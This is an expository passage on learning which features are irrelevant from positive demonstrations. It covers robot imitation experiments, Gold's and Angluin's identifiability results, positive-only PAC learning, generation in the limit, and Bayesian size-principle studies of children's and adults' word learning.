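The robot decides which concepts are relevant by comparing the demonstration with background readings. The teacher first drives it around the rooms without the object it will have to push, and the robot records how active each concept is. The teacher then brings in a blue box and drives the robot so that it pushes the box to the storage room. For each concept, the robot uses a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, to compare 40 readings from the first phase with 60 from the second. If the difference is not significant, the robot treats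 the concept as irrelevant to when it should act. It weights each remaining concept according to how often and how strongly the concept was active during the demonstration.

This removes the furniture and the rooms, which were there in both phases. It would also remove lighting that was always on, which the most specific guess would have kept as a requirement. The t-test instead assumes that whatever was present all along does not matter, so a teacher who wants the robot to work only when the lights are on would have to switch them off for the first phase.

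The test could not remove "blue", because nothing blue was present until the box arrived. "Blue" received a weight of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for "box". All the colour concepts together received 43 per cent of the total weight, although the lesson was about moving things to storage. The 60 readings all come from one demonstration with one blue box, so they show that blue was new to the scene but not whether the teacher cared about it.

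Fonooni and colleagues then checked whether a red ball would trigger the same behaviour. The ball shares no specific property with the blue box, but it is a movable object and has a colour, so some activation reached the learned behaviour through those general concepts. The total was 0.5246 out of a maximum of 0.8214, or just under 64 per cent. This exceeded the designers' threshold of 60 per cent, so the robot accepted the ball, but it would not have at a threshold of 65 per cent. The experiment used one demonstration and one new object, and did not test any object that the robot should have left alone.

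### Repeated demonstrations and simulated ants

*Cognitive Interactive Robot Learning* (Fonooni, 2014) compares this method with three alternatives. The simplest keeps every concept that the robot perceives during the demonstration, which is suitable only if all of them matter. Another has no background phase. Instead, the teacher repeats the demonstration at least once, and a statistical test selects as relevant the concepts whose activation varies least between demonstrations. This alternative resembles the most specific guess and can be misled by the same coincidences.

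Fonooni reports that this test works best when the demonstrations are almost identical, and that it may miss relevant concepts when they differ a lot. This is a problem for the teacher, because the test handles worst the demonstrations that are most informative for the wildcard language, which are those that differ in every irrelevant feature.

The remaining method tolerates more noise. In *Applying Ant Colony Optimization algorithms for high-level behavior learning and reproduction*, Fonooni, Jevtić and colleagues (2015) replaced the statistical test with a search technique modelled on how ants find short paths to food. Simulated ants travel through the network from each active concept to the new behaviour and leave pheromone on the links. Concepts that are strongly active and only a few links away from the behaviour collect the most pheromone, and the robot treats these as the relevant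 ones.

In one experiment, a robot learned to put cylindrical, triangular and square objects into matching baskets, regardless of colour and size. For each shape, the robot saw two demonstrations with different objects and was then given a third, new object. It selected the right behaviour each time. However, the two demonstration objects for each shape differed in both colour and size, so the most specific guess in the wildcard language would also have ignored those features. The experiment therefore does not show whether the method could identify an irrelevant feature that stayed the same in both demonstrations.

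None of the four methods can learn a behaviour that depends on something being absent, such as cleaning a table only when nobody is sitting at it. Fonooni also acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the network, and that missing or incorrect information in it can spoil what the robot learns. Later researchers have used language models to judge what is relevant, which avoids building a network by hand.

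Fonooni proposes *priming*, a term from the psychology of memory, for demonstrations that remain ambiguous however often the teacher repeats them. Before the demonstration, someone activates concepts related to the teacher's aim, for instance by showing the robot a relevant object or feature, so that the robot favors those concepts when it interprets the demonstration. In his experiments, priming sped up learning and let the robot identify the teacher's intention from a single demonstration. However, the person who chooses what to prime must already know which features matter, and priming gives the robot that knowledge before the demonstration begins.

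## When positive examples are enough: results from learning theory

Demonstrations can never rule out the hypothesis "any object", but a robot may still learn to do the right thing without being certain that it is right. Whether this is possible depends on what counts as success. Learning theorists have studied learners that must end up with the correct hypothesis, make few errors on new objects, or only produce something acceptable. In many hypothesis spaces, demonstrations are not enough to identify the correct hypothesis but are enough to produce something acceptable.

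### Gold's theorem

In 1967, Mark Gold published a model of learning called *identification in the limit*, partly to study how children learn a language. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the research that followed. In Gold's model, the learner receives an endless sequence of positive examples. They may come in any order and may repeat, but every member of the target must eventually appear. After each example, the learner names a hypothesis. It succeeds if, from some point on, it keeps naming the same correct hypothesis, though nobody tells it when it has reached that point.

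A single learner can succeed for every hypothesis in the space of all finite sets by always naming exactly the set of examples seen so far. Gold proved that if one infinite set is added to this space, no learner can succeed for every hypothesis in it.

To see why, suppose a learner can identify every finite set, and number the members of the infinite set 1, 2, 3 and so on. The teacher shows object 1 repeatedly. This is a valid way to teach the set {1}, so the learner must eventually name {1}. The teacher then shows object 2 repeatedly until the learner names {1, 2}, moves on to object 3, and so on. Every member of the infinite set eventually appears, so this is also a valid way to teach the infinite set. But the learner never stops changing its answer, so it never identifies that set.

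The trick also works when every set is infinite. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a space that contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of integers from that one upwards. The teacher counts up from 0 until the learner names "0 and above", then adds −1 and keeps counting up until the learner names "−1 and above", and so on. Every integer eventually appears, but the learner never settles on the set of all integers.

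Gold's theorem applies directly to irrelevant features. Suppose a robot can distinguish infinitely many colours, and its hypotheses can allow any set of them. If the robot can identify every finite set of colours, it will fail when the teacher accepts all colours, so it cannot learn that colour is irrelevant.

The wildcard language avoids the problem even with infinitely many colours. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that a space is identifiable if each instance belongs to only finitely many of its hypotheses. An object with *n* features belongs to 2ⁿ wildcard hypotheses, however many values each feature can take. Wright later proved, in a result Lange and colleagues also describe, that rules joining up to a fixed number of wildcard hypotheses with "or" are also identifiable. Without that limit, the rules can describe every finite set of objects, and Gold's theorem applies again.

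### Angluin's tell-tales

Angluin also found that tell-tales separate identifiable spaces from the others. A *tell-tale* for a hypothesis *L* is a finite set of members of *L* that no smaller hypothesis inside *L* fully contains. Once the teacher has shown the whole tell-tale, the learner can name *L* without risking that the target is a smaller hypothesis inside it.

Every hypothesis in an identifiable space must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its members that no smaller hypothesis inside it also contains. If a learner can identify *L*, some finite set of examples makes it name *L* and stay with *L* as long as it sees only members of *L*. If a smaller hypothesis inside *L* contained all those examples, the learner would also stay with *L* when the teacher wanted the smaller one, and so fail to identify the smaller one. Conversely, a space is identifiable if every hypothesis has a tell-tale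 and a program can list the members of each tell-tale, even if the program cannot tell when the list is complete.

In the room with two types of object and three colours, the smallest tell-tales have the following sizes.

| Target | Every non-empty set of objects | A set of values for each feature | Wildcard language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A green ball | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A ball of any colour | 3 | 3 | 2 |
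| Any object | 6 | 3 | 2 |

With finitely many kinds of object, every hypothesis is a finite set and can serve as its own tell-tale, so all three spaces are identifiable. The robot only has to choose a smallest hypothesis consistent with the examples. Once the teacher has shown every wanted kind of object, that hypothesis is the target, and the robot's choice no longer changes.

However, the robot cannot tell that it has finished learning. After the green, red and blue balls, its guess is "a ball of any colour" in all three spaces, but the next demonstration could still show a cube. Only a robot that has reached "any object" can tell, because no broader hypothesis is left.

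Kleinberg and Mullainathan show with just two candidates that a learner can succeed in the limit even though no fixed number of examples guarantees that it is right. One candidate is the set of all strings of letters, and the other is the set of strings of even length. The learner can name the even-length set until an odd-length string appears and then switch. But if the correct answer is the set of all strings, the teacher can show any number of even-length strings first, and the learner is wrong until an odd-length one appears.

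Always naming a smallest set consistent with the examples guards against over-general guesses, which positive examples cannot expose, but Lange and colleagues point out that this policy is hard to carry out when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Some hypothesis spaces can be identified only by programs that sometimes guess too broadly, because no program can work out in advance when a tell-tale is complete. This problem does not arise in a room with six kinds of object.

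### Making few errors on new objects

A robot has to act after a limited number of examples, so it needs a guarantee that doesn't hold only in the limit. In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced, the examples come at random from some source. After a set number of examples, the learner must, with high probability, have a hypothesis that is wrong about only a small share of new objects from that source.

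According to *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026), Natarajan began the study of PAC learning from positive examples in 1987. He required that the learner never accept an unwanted object. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) describes the natural strategy, which is to accept an object only if every hypothesis consistent with the examples accepts it. The target is one of those hypotheses, so every object the learner accepts belongs to the target.

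This common part may not be a hypothesis in the space, but it always is if the space has finitely many hypotheses and is *closed under intersection*, meaning that the overlap of any two hypotheses is also a hypothesis. The strategy then works as long as the space is not too rich. Richness is usually measured by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of objects that the hypotheses can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. According to *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025), Natarajan's exact result requires a finite VC dimension and a condition slightly weaker than closure under intersection. Roughly, every set of demonstrations must have a single smallest hypothesis that contains it.

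The wildcard language meets this condition. The overlap of "a ball of any colour" and "a green object of any type" is "a green ball". In general, the overlap of two wildcard hypotheses fixes every feature that either one fixes. The overlap would be empty only if they fixed the same feature to different values, which two hypotheses that accept the same demonstration cannot do. The overlap of all the consistent hypotheses is the most specific guess.

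Suppose the robot perceives 20 features, each with two values, and must accept at least 95 per cent of the wanted objects. After the first demonstration, 2²⁰ wildcard hypotheses are left. A hypothesis that rejects more than 5 per cent of the wanted objects has less than a 0.95ⁿ chance of surviving *n* more random demonstrations. The chance that any such hypothesis survives is therefore below 2²⁰ × 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent when *n* is 329. So 330 demonstrations, including the first, are enough to be 95 per cent sure, even if some features seldom vary. In a new room, the robot may reject more of the wanted objects, but it will still accept no unwanted ones if the wildcard language can express the target.

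### Why "red or round" is harder

Now suppose the robot's hypotheses are rules such as "red or round", which accept an object that meets at least one of two conditions. The teacher has it grip a red cube and a green ball. "Red or round" accepts both, and so does "green or a cube". Each rule also accepts two other kinds of object, but the only kinds both rules accept are the two the teacher showed. No rule of this form accepts only those two, so the space is not closed under intersection, and the robot has no safe rule to choose. If it chooses "green or a cube" when the teacher meant "red or round", it will wrongly collect blue cubes.

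The robot could act on the overlap itself, even though no single rule describes it. If a learner may output any set and may sometimes accept too much, positive examples are instead enough exactly when the space of all finite overlaps has a finite VC dimension. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* credits a 1989 result for this. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025), the proofs behind this condition also apply when wanted objects make up at least a fixed share of all objects.

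With finitely many features, the VC dimension is always finite, so what matters is how fast it grows as engineers add features. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) gives the condition that, for the overlaps, it must grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. Whether "or" rules pass depends on how many alternatives they allow:

- *With any number of alternatives*, they fail. "Red, blue or a cube" accepts everything except green balls, and similar rules leave out any other single kind of object. Their overlaps can therefore form any set at all, which puts the robot back in the unrestricted space.
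- *With at most two alternatives*, they pass. With 20 two-valued features there are 820 such rules and so at most 2⁸²⁰ overlaps. By the same calculation as before, about 11,140 demonstrations are enough, compared with 330 for the wildcard language.

Natarajan conjectured that his condition would still be necessary for a learner that may make both kinds of error but must choose a hypothesis from the space. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* refutes this with a space that is not closed under intersection. When the safe overlap is not itself a hypothesis, the learner picks at random among hypotheses slightly larger than the overlap, so any particular unwanted object is unlikely to be in the one it picks.

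### Producing something acceptable

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's setting but give the learner an easier task, *generation in the limit*. After each example, the learner must produce an instance it has not yet seen. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the target. They prove that a single algorithm can do this for any list of candidate targets, even an infinite one, provided each candidate is an infinite set. If the target were finite, the learner would eventually run out of new instances.

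The room with the balls shows why producing a new acceptable object is easier than identifying the target. After seeing a green ball and a red ball, a robot with the wildcard language still has to decide whether cubes are acceptable before it can identify the target. But it can already pick up a blue ball, which is acceptable under both remaining hypotheses. An over-general hypothesis does no harm if the robot never picks up the objects that the hypothesis wrongly includes.

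The same idea works for any finite list of infinite candidates. Some groups of candidates may have only finitely many members in common. Let *N* be the size of the largest such overlap. After *N* + 1 different examples, all the candidates still consistent with them share at least *N* + 1 members, so their overlap is infinite. The learner can then produce new members of the overlap forever, and all of them belong to the target.

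With an infinite list, the consistent candidates may have nothing in common beyond the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead goes through the list in order, looking for consistent candidates that lie inside every earlier consistent candidate. It produces a new instance from the last such candidate found so far. Every candidate listed before the target either contains the whole target or eventually fails to fit an example. Once those that fail have been ruled out, the target lies inside every earlier consistent candidate, and any later candidate that passes the same test lies inside the target. The algorithm's output is therefore eventually always correct, even if the algorithm never identifies the target.

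This algorithm can lose *breadth*, the share of the target that the learner ever produces. Because it keeps moving to smaller sets, its output may come from an ever narrower part of the target. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, note that for some lists this part is a zero fraction of the target. Kleinberg and Wei found a different algorithm that always covers at least half of the target. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the learner is not allowed to repeat the teacher's examples, and the teacher may already have shown the other half.

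How much breadth matters depends on the task. A robot that only picks up green balls can succeed if the teacher wants it to fetch any ball, but it fails if it has to clear balls of every color from the floor.

Generation also has limits when the space is too large to list. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for some spaces a learner may never produce a single correct instance. The space of all infinite sets of objects is a simple example. The teacher can always show an object the learner has not yet produced, and the target can be exactly the set of objects shown, which makes everything the learner produces wrong.

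### Detecting unacceptable output

A person might accept a robot that collects only some of the balls but still want to know whether it will ever bring a cube. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study this kind of check for *hallucinations*, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. In their setup, a detector sees examples of true statements and can find out, for any statement, whether the language model produces it. The detector must eventually judge correctly whether everything the model produces is true.

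They prove that such a detector exists exactly when the space is identifiable in Gold's sense. A learner that has identified the target can check a model's output against it. Conversely, we can use a detector to identify the target by giving it each candidate in turn as if it were the model's output. The detector eventually accepts only the candidates that lie inside the target, and the examples eventually rule out any candidate that omits part of it. The first candidate to pass both tests is then eventually the target.

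Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the setting with the multiples of each whole number. If the target is the even numbers, a model that produces multiples of 4 is fine and one that produces multiples of 3 is not. They also say that no detector exists for this collection, which seems to be a mistake. Each number is a multiple of only finitely many others, so the collection is identifiable by Angluin's result, and a detector therefore exists by their theorem. A learner can identify the target by naming the largest number that divides every example.

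With labelled negative examples, detection becomes possible for every list of candidates. The detector eventually sees every statement labelled true or false, so some label contradicts each wrong candidate, including the over-general ones. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models with human feedback. The theorem assumes that the detector has unlimited computing time and that every statement is clearly true or false.

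### Learning to answer from correct demonstrations

In many tasks, a learner has to give one good answer to each question. For example, a robot may face a different set of objects each time and have to grip one that the teacher would accept. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem with language models in mind in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. Each demonstration pairs a question with one correct answer, though other answers may be equally correct. They assume that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a known, finite set, but they assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among the correct answers.

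The usual way to train on such data is *maximum likelihood*, which makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. Joshi and colleagues show that it can fail even with only two candidate rules, one that accepts only the answer 0 and one that accepts both 0 and 1. If the first rule is true, every demonstration shows 0, which fits both rules. On a question outside the training data, the trained system may follow the second rule and answer 1. If most questions are new, it can be wrong almost every time, however many demonstrations it has seen.

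One version of maximum likelihood assumes that the demonstrator is equally likely to give any correct answer. It can go wrong when a demonstrator favours a few answers, because it may then select a false rule that accepts fewer answers than the true one.

In the two-rule example, the learner could simply answer 0, which both rules accept. When no answer satisfies every remaining rule, it could choose the one that satisfies the most. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can lead to almost as many mistakes as there are rules. Their own algorithm does much better by giving each rule a weight, which starts at 1:

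1. The learner gives the answer whose supporting rules have the greatest total weight.
2. It then sees a correct answer, but nobody tells it whether its own was correct.
3. It sets the weight of every rule that rejects the demonstrated answer to zero.
4. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own.

The total weight never increases. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so step 3 removes at least as much weight as step 4 adds. The true rule accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After *M* mistakes, its weight is 2ᴹ. This cannot exceed the total, which started at the number of rules, so *M* is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number. With the 12 wildcard hypotheses for balls and cubes, the robot would grip an unwanted object at most three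 times, provided that each scene contains a wanted one.

When questions come at random, the algorithm's error rate falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations. An extended version copes with imperfect demonstrators, though it may need many more demonstrations. The algorithm does not identify the true rule, and Joshi and colleagues stress that demonstrations may not be enough to do so. The guarantees are theoretical, and a straightforward program would have to store a weight for every rule, which is impractical for large models.

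Several papers extended this work in 2026. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) lets the learner give two or more answers and counts the best one. Imperfect demonstrations then no longer make learning harder, but the paper still assumes a known, finite set of rules. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) replace the number of rules with finer measures that also cover infinite sets.

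In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) compare learning from demonstrations with learning from the full list of correct answers to each training question. In one of their examples, every question has three possible answers. All but one of the candidate rules accept answer 1 on every question, plus either 2 or 3 depending on the question. The remaining rule always accepts 2 and 3 and never accepts 1. One full list shows the learner whether 1 is acceptable, and it can then answer every question with 1 if it is, or with 2 if it isn't. But if a demonstrator never shows answer 1, the learner cannot tell whether 1 is acceptable or predict which of 2 and 3 is safe on a new question. With infinitely many questions and rules, no number of demonstrations solves this.

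Hanneke and colleagues prove that, if no question has more than ℓ correct answers, demonstrations are enough exactly when the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 rules are learnable from full lists of correct answers. Even then, demonstrations can be much less efficient than full lists. With at most two correct answers per question, halving the error can require about four times as many demonstrations, but only about twice as many full lists.

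### A robot with 20 features

Gold's theorem does not apply to a robot with finitely many features, each with finitely many values, because all its hypotheses are finite sets. But there can still be far too many kinds of object, since 20 two-valued features give 1,048,576. The table compares the wildcard language with the unrestricted space, assuming each contains the target.

| What the robot must do | Wildcard language | Every non-empty set of objects |
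|---|---|---|
| End up with the right hypothesis | At most 2 well-chosen demonstrations | One demonstration of every wanted kind |
| Be 95 per cent sure of accepting 95 per cent of wanted objects | 330 random demonstrations are enough | About 14 million random demonstrations are enough |
| Grip one wanted object in each scene | At most 31 mistakes | At most 1,048,575 mistakes |

The robot can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant features from a realistic number of demonstrations, but only if its hypothesis space is small and contains what the teacher wants. An engineer cannot use the theorems to find out whether the space contains what the teacher wants. The robot needs to decide which features are irrelevant if it has to find everything the teacher wants or recognise what the teacher does not want, but it may not need to if it only has to fetch something acceptable.

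None of these guarantees depends on why the teacher chose a particular example.

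## How the choice of examples becomes evidence

Suppose a room holds one object of each of the six kinds, and the teacher has the robot grip a ball ten times in a row, putting it back each time. "Any object" still fits all ten demonstrations, but a person watching would conclude that the teacher wants balls, since someone who would accept any object would probably have chosen a cube by then. Candidate elimination cannot reach this conclusion, because it checks only whether a hypothesis fits the demonstrations. The person also considers how likely those demonstrations would be if the hypothesis were true.

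### The size principle

Bayesian inference turns this reasoning into a calculation. Before the lesson, the learner gives each hypothesis a *prior* probability. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the teacher would give these demonstrations if the hypothesis were true. The learner multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives each hypothesis its *posterior* probability. To compare two hypotheses, the learner can multiply the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods.

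The likelihood depends on how the teacher chooses examples. The simplest assumption is that the teacher picks at random from the things that are wanted, with each thing equally likely every time. If a hypothesis accepts *k* things, the probability of any particular one is 1/*k*, and the probability of a particular sequence of *n* demonstrations is (1/*k*)ⁿ. If the hypothesis rejects any of the demonstrated things, its likelihood is zero. When two hypotheses both fit the demonstrations, the one that accepts fewer things has the higher likelihood, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of demonstrations. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the *size principle*.

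In the room with six objects, three fit "any ball" and all six fit "any object", so each ball the robot grips doubles the odds in favour of "any ball". After ten balls, the odds are 1,024 times their starting value. The likelihood of "any object" never reaches zero, so the survival proof still holds, but the robot can now treat that hypothesis as very improbable and leave the cubes alone.

The same calculation applies to Bensch and Hellström's teacher, who wants only green balls and has a robot that can distinguish 100 colours. Suppose the room has one ball of each colour, and the robot initially considers "any ball" 1,000 times as likely as "a green ball" to be what the teacher wants. The teacher is certain to pick a green ball if only green will do, but has a 1/100 chance of picking one if any ball will do, so each green pick multiplies the odds in favour of "a green ball" by 100.

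| Green balls shown | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for "any ball" |
| 1 | 10 to 1 for "any ball" |
| 2 | 10 to 1 for "a green ball" |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 for "a green ball" |

Elimination could never settle this case, but here two demonstrations overturn a strong initial belief. So demonstrations can provide evidence that a feature matters, as long as the robot is right about how the teacher chooses them.

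The strength of the evidence depends on how many values a feature has. Suppose the room also has a cube in each of the 100 colours. "A ball of any colour" fits 100 objects, and "a green object of any type" fits only two. A single green ball favours the second description by 50 to 1, because a random choice would land on that ball one time in two under the second description and one time in 100 under the first. With only three colours, the same ball would favour the second by 3 to 2.

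Xu and Tenenbaum use this idea to explain an experiment by Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell on words for unfamiliar solid things. When people saw one thing with a complex, irregular shape, they tended to take the new word as a name for its material, but when they saw several things with the same irregular shape and material, they tended to take it as a name for that kind of object. Shape and material had both stayed constant, so elimination would not explain the change. Xu and Tenenbaum assume that people distinguish more shapes than materials, which makes a repeated shape a more suspicious coincidence than a repeated material.

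### Evidence that colour does not matter

Suppose instead that the teacher wants balls of every colour, and the robot grips a red ball, a green one and a blue one, again from a room with 100 colours. "Any colour" gives this sequence a probability of (1/100)³, or one in a million. "Only red, green and blue" gives it a probability of (1/3)³, or one in 27, so the size principle strongly favours the narrower hypothesis.

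However, before the lesson the robot had no reason to single out those three colours. There are 161,700 ways to choose three colours from 100. Suppose the robot gives "any colour" a prior probability equal to the total for all the three-colour hypotheses, which are equally likely. The three-colour hypothesis that fits the examples then starts with 1/161,700 of the prior probability of "any colour". Multiplying this by 1/27 gives about one in 4.4 million, compared with one in a million for "any colour". The odds are therefore about 4.4 to 1 that colour is irrelevant.

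If the fourth ball is green again, the conclusion reverses. That ball has a probability of 1/3 under the three-colour hypothesis and 1/100 under "any colour", so the odds become about 7.6 to 1 for the three colours. If the fourth ball is purple, no three-colour hypothesis fits. The alternatives to "any colour" are then sets of four colours, and the odds for "any colour" are better against those than they were against sets of three.

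| Balls shown, all in different colours | Odds for "any colour" over "exactly that many colours" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 24 to 1 |

In each row, "any colour" starts with the same probability as all the sets of that size combined. A teacher who accepts any colour and picks at random has only a 3 per cent chance of repeating a colour on the fourth ball, while one who wants three colours is certain to repeat one. The fourth ball is therefore quite informative whether or not it repeats a colour. A robot that only eliminates hypotheses from the full list of colour sets would need to see all 100 colours before concluding that any colour is acceptable.

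This rapid progress comes from the prior as well as from the demonstrations. The robot gave one hypothesis, "any colour", as much initial probability as 161,700 others combined. The wildcard language makes a stronger version of this assumption by leaving those others out altogether. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set instead starts with the same probability, the size principle always ranks highest the set that contains exactly the examples seen, which does not generalise to any new example.

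Averaging over all the sets, weighted by their posterior probabilities, does not solve the problem. After seeing the red, green and blue balls, the robot would give a purple ball just under an even chance of being acceptable, because there are vastly more sets of around 50 colours than small ones, and nearly half of those that fit contain purple. The size principle can therefore help a robot choose among a limited number of plausible hypotheses, but the engineer must still judge which ones are plausible.

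### When the teacher had no other colour to choose

Now suppose every ball in the room is green. A teacher who would accept any ball has to grip a green one, just like a teacher who wants only green. The demonstration is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 for "any ball", however many green balls the robot grips.

The calculation must therefore count the objects the teacher could have chosen, not the colours the robot can tell apart. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) defines the size of a hypothesis as the number of objects in the room that fit it. If 95 per cent of the balls are green, each green ball the teacher chooses multiplies the odds of "a green ball" over "any ball" by only 1/0.95, about 1.05. The robot would need 135 green balls in a row before it favoured "a green ball". If it wrongly assumed that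 all 100 colours were equally common, it would switch after two.

If the lighting never changes, the teacher could not have shown any other lighting, so the constant lighting is no evidence that the teacher cares about it. In the same way, picking a green ball in the room with only green balls is no evidence of a preference for green.

Shafto and colleagues distinguish two assumptions about where examples come from. Under *strong sampling*, which the calculations above assume, someone draws each example from the members of the concept. Under *weak sampling*, someone picks an object without regard to the concept and then labels it correctly. Such an object is equally probable under every hypothesis, so its label can eliminate hypotheses but cannot change the odds between those that remain.

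For example, the teacher might demonstrate with one green ball and then let the robot choose. If the robot picks more green balls because they resemble the first, and the teacher approves each one, the repeated color reflects the robot's choices and is not evidence that the teacher wants green. This holds even though the approved objects may be the same ones the teacher would have chosen.

The robot can also allow for both deliberate and indiscriminate choices. Suppose there is one ball of each of the 100 colours, and the robot assumes that the teacher deliberately picks only one demonstration in ten from the wanted objects and picks the other nine regardless of what is wanted. Each green ball then shifts the odds by a factor of about 11 instead of 100, so overturning the initial odds of 1,000 to 1 takes three green balls instead of two. Even a modest chance that the choice was deliberate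 therefore makes a run of green informative, provided that other colours were available.

### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason this way when they learn words. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep" cannot tell whether the word means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Hearing two more Dalmatians called "feps" would not rule out any of these meanings. But if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

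In the first experiment, 22 university students saw photographs of one or three examples of a made-up word, then picked which of 24 more photographs the word also applied to. When the examples were Dalmatians, the choices were two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. The students also learned words from examples of peppers and trucks.

A later experiment used toys with 36 children aged three and four. An experimenter asked about ten toys in turn, with questions such as "Is this a fep?" One group saw one example, which the experimenter named three times, and the other saw three examples, named once each, so both groups heard the word equally often. The table uses dogs to stand for all the categories, but its figures are averages across animals, vegetables and vehicles.

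| Examples shown | Adults accepting other dogs | Adults accepting other animals | Children accepting other dogs | Children accepting other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The drop from 76 to 16 per cent among adults is hard to explain by elimination, because the two extra Dalmatians ruled out no meaning that the first had left open. A learner that always makes the most specific guess would have restricted the word to Dalmatians from the start, which matches the adults fairly well after three examples but not after one. Under the size principle, the prior has most influence at first, and the preference for small hypotheses overwhelms it as examples accumulate. With enough examples, the Bayesian learner also behaves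 as if it always makes the most specific guess.

Xu and Tenenbaum also compared their model's predictions with the averaged results. They built its hypotheses from the adults' ratings of how similar the objects were. The correlation with the adults' answers was 0.89, and it rose to 0.99 when they added a preference for everyday categories such as "dog" and adjusted its strength to fit the data. The same preference did not improve the fit for children. These correlations summarise only a dozen averages for each age group, so they are less impressive than they may seem. The comparison with a version of the model that lacked the size principle is more informative, because that version could not reproduce the sharp narrowing after three similar examples.

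In another study, Xu and Tenenbaum used unfamiliar computer-drawn objects and varied who chose the examples. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three similar objects and named each one. In the other, the experimenter named the first object and asked the child to find two more, with a sticker as the reward for getting both right. The children picked objects that resembled the first, so the examples were essentially the same in both conditions. Yet children and adults restricted the word to the narrow category when the experimenter had chosen all three examples, and extended it to the broader category when they had chosen the other two themselves. This is fairly direct evidence that people take the source of examples into account.

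People do not always follow the size principle. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested judgements about which things share a property. People followed the principle more often when he made it explicit that the examples came from the things with the property, but still not consistently.

In *Visual Concept Learning*, Jia, Abbott and colleagues built the size principle into a system that learns from photographs. An ordinary image classifier identifies each example, and a Bayesian model then chooses among nested categories such as Dalmatian, dog and animal. They gave the system five positive examples of each concept and compared its judgements of new images with people's. They report that it came closer to human judgements than standard image-recognition methods, which were poor at determining how far to generalise without negative examples.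 The system took its categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images arranged in a hierarchy, rather than discovering them itself.

### A dispute about timing

*Learning words in space and time* (Spencer, Perone and colleagues, 2011) questioned whether the word-learning results came from reasoning about coincidences, and proposed that they depended on attention and memory. Seeing three Dalmatians side by side makes it easy to compare their details, which might draw attention to what is special about Dalmatians. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared or reversed when people saw the examples one after another. Timing should not matter to a learner that uses the size principle, since the examples are the same either way.

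In an unpublished report, *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) did find the effect both when the examples were shown one after another and when they were shown together. They also found it when the three examples were identical. They recruited 511 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and tested different people in each condition so that one trial could not influence another.

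In *Still suspicious*, Molly Lewis and Michael Frank then ran 12 studies to find out which difference between the earlier experiments was responsible. They reproduced both sets of results and concluded that the order of the trials mattered but the timing of the examples did not. The adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's first experiment saw all the words with one example before any of the words with three. Someone who has just learned a word from a single Dalmatian may wonder why the experimenter is now showing three, and take the extra examples as a hint that the new word is narrower.

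This explanation cannot account for the children's results, because each child saw either one example or three, not both. It also cannot account for the results of Goldberg and colleagues. The effect therefore seems real, but its size among adults partly reflects what they think the experimenter is trying to tell them.

### Demonstrators who mean to teach

A good teacher chooses examples deliberately rather than at random. Someone who wants balls of every colour and has time for two demonstrations will choose two different colours, because two green balls would be misleading. A learner who knows this can draw a stronger conclusion from two green balls than the size principle allows.

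Shafto and colleagues describe this with two linked rules:

- *The teacher* chooses a set of examples with a probability proportional to the confidence it would give the learner in the correct hypothesis.
- *The learner* applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's probabilities as the likelihoods.

Each rule depends on the other, so the calculation starts from random choice and repeats both rules until the probabilities stop changing. (In the general model, the teacher's rule raises the learner's confidence to a power that measures how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. Shafto and colleagues set this power to one throughout.)

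Suppose a room contains only a red, a green and a blue ball, and the teacher will give two demonstrations, possibly with the same ball. The teacher wants red only, green only, blue only or any colour, and the learner considers these four equally likely. A teacher who wants green only will always show green twice, while one who wants any colour and chooses at random will do so with probability 1/9. After two green demonstrations, the odds are therefore 9 to 1 for "green" over "any colour".

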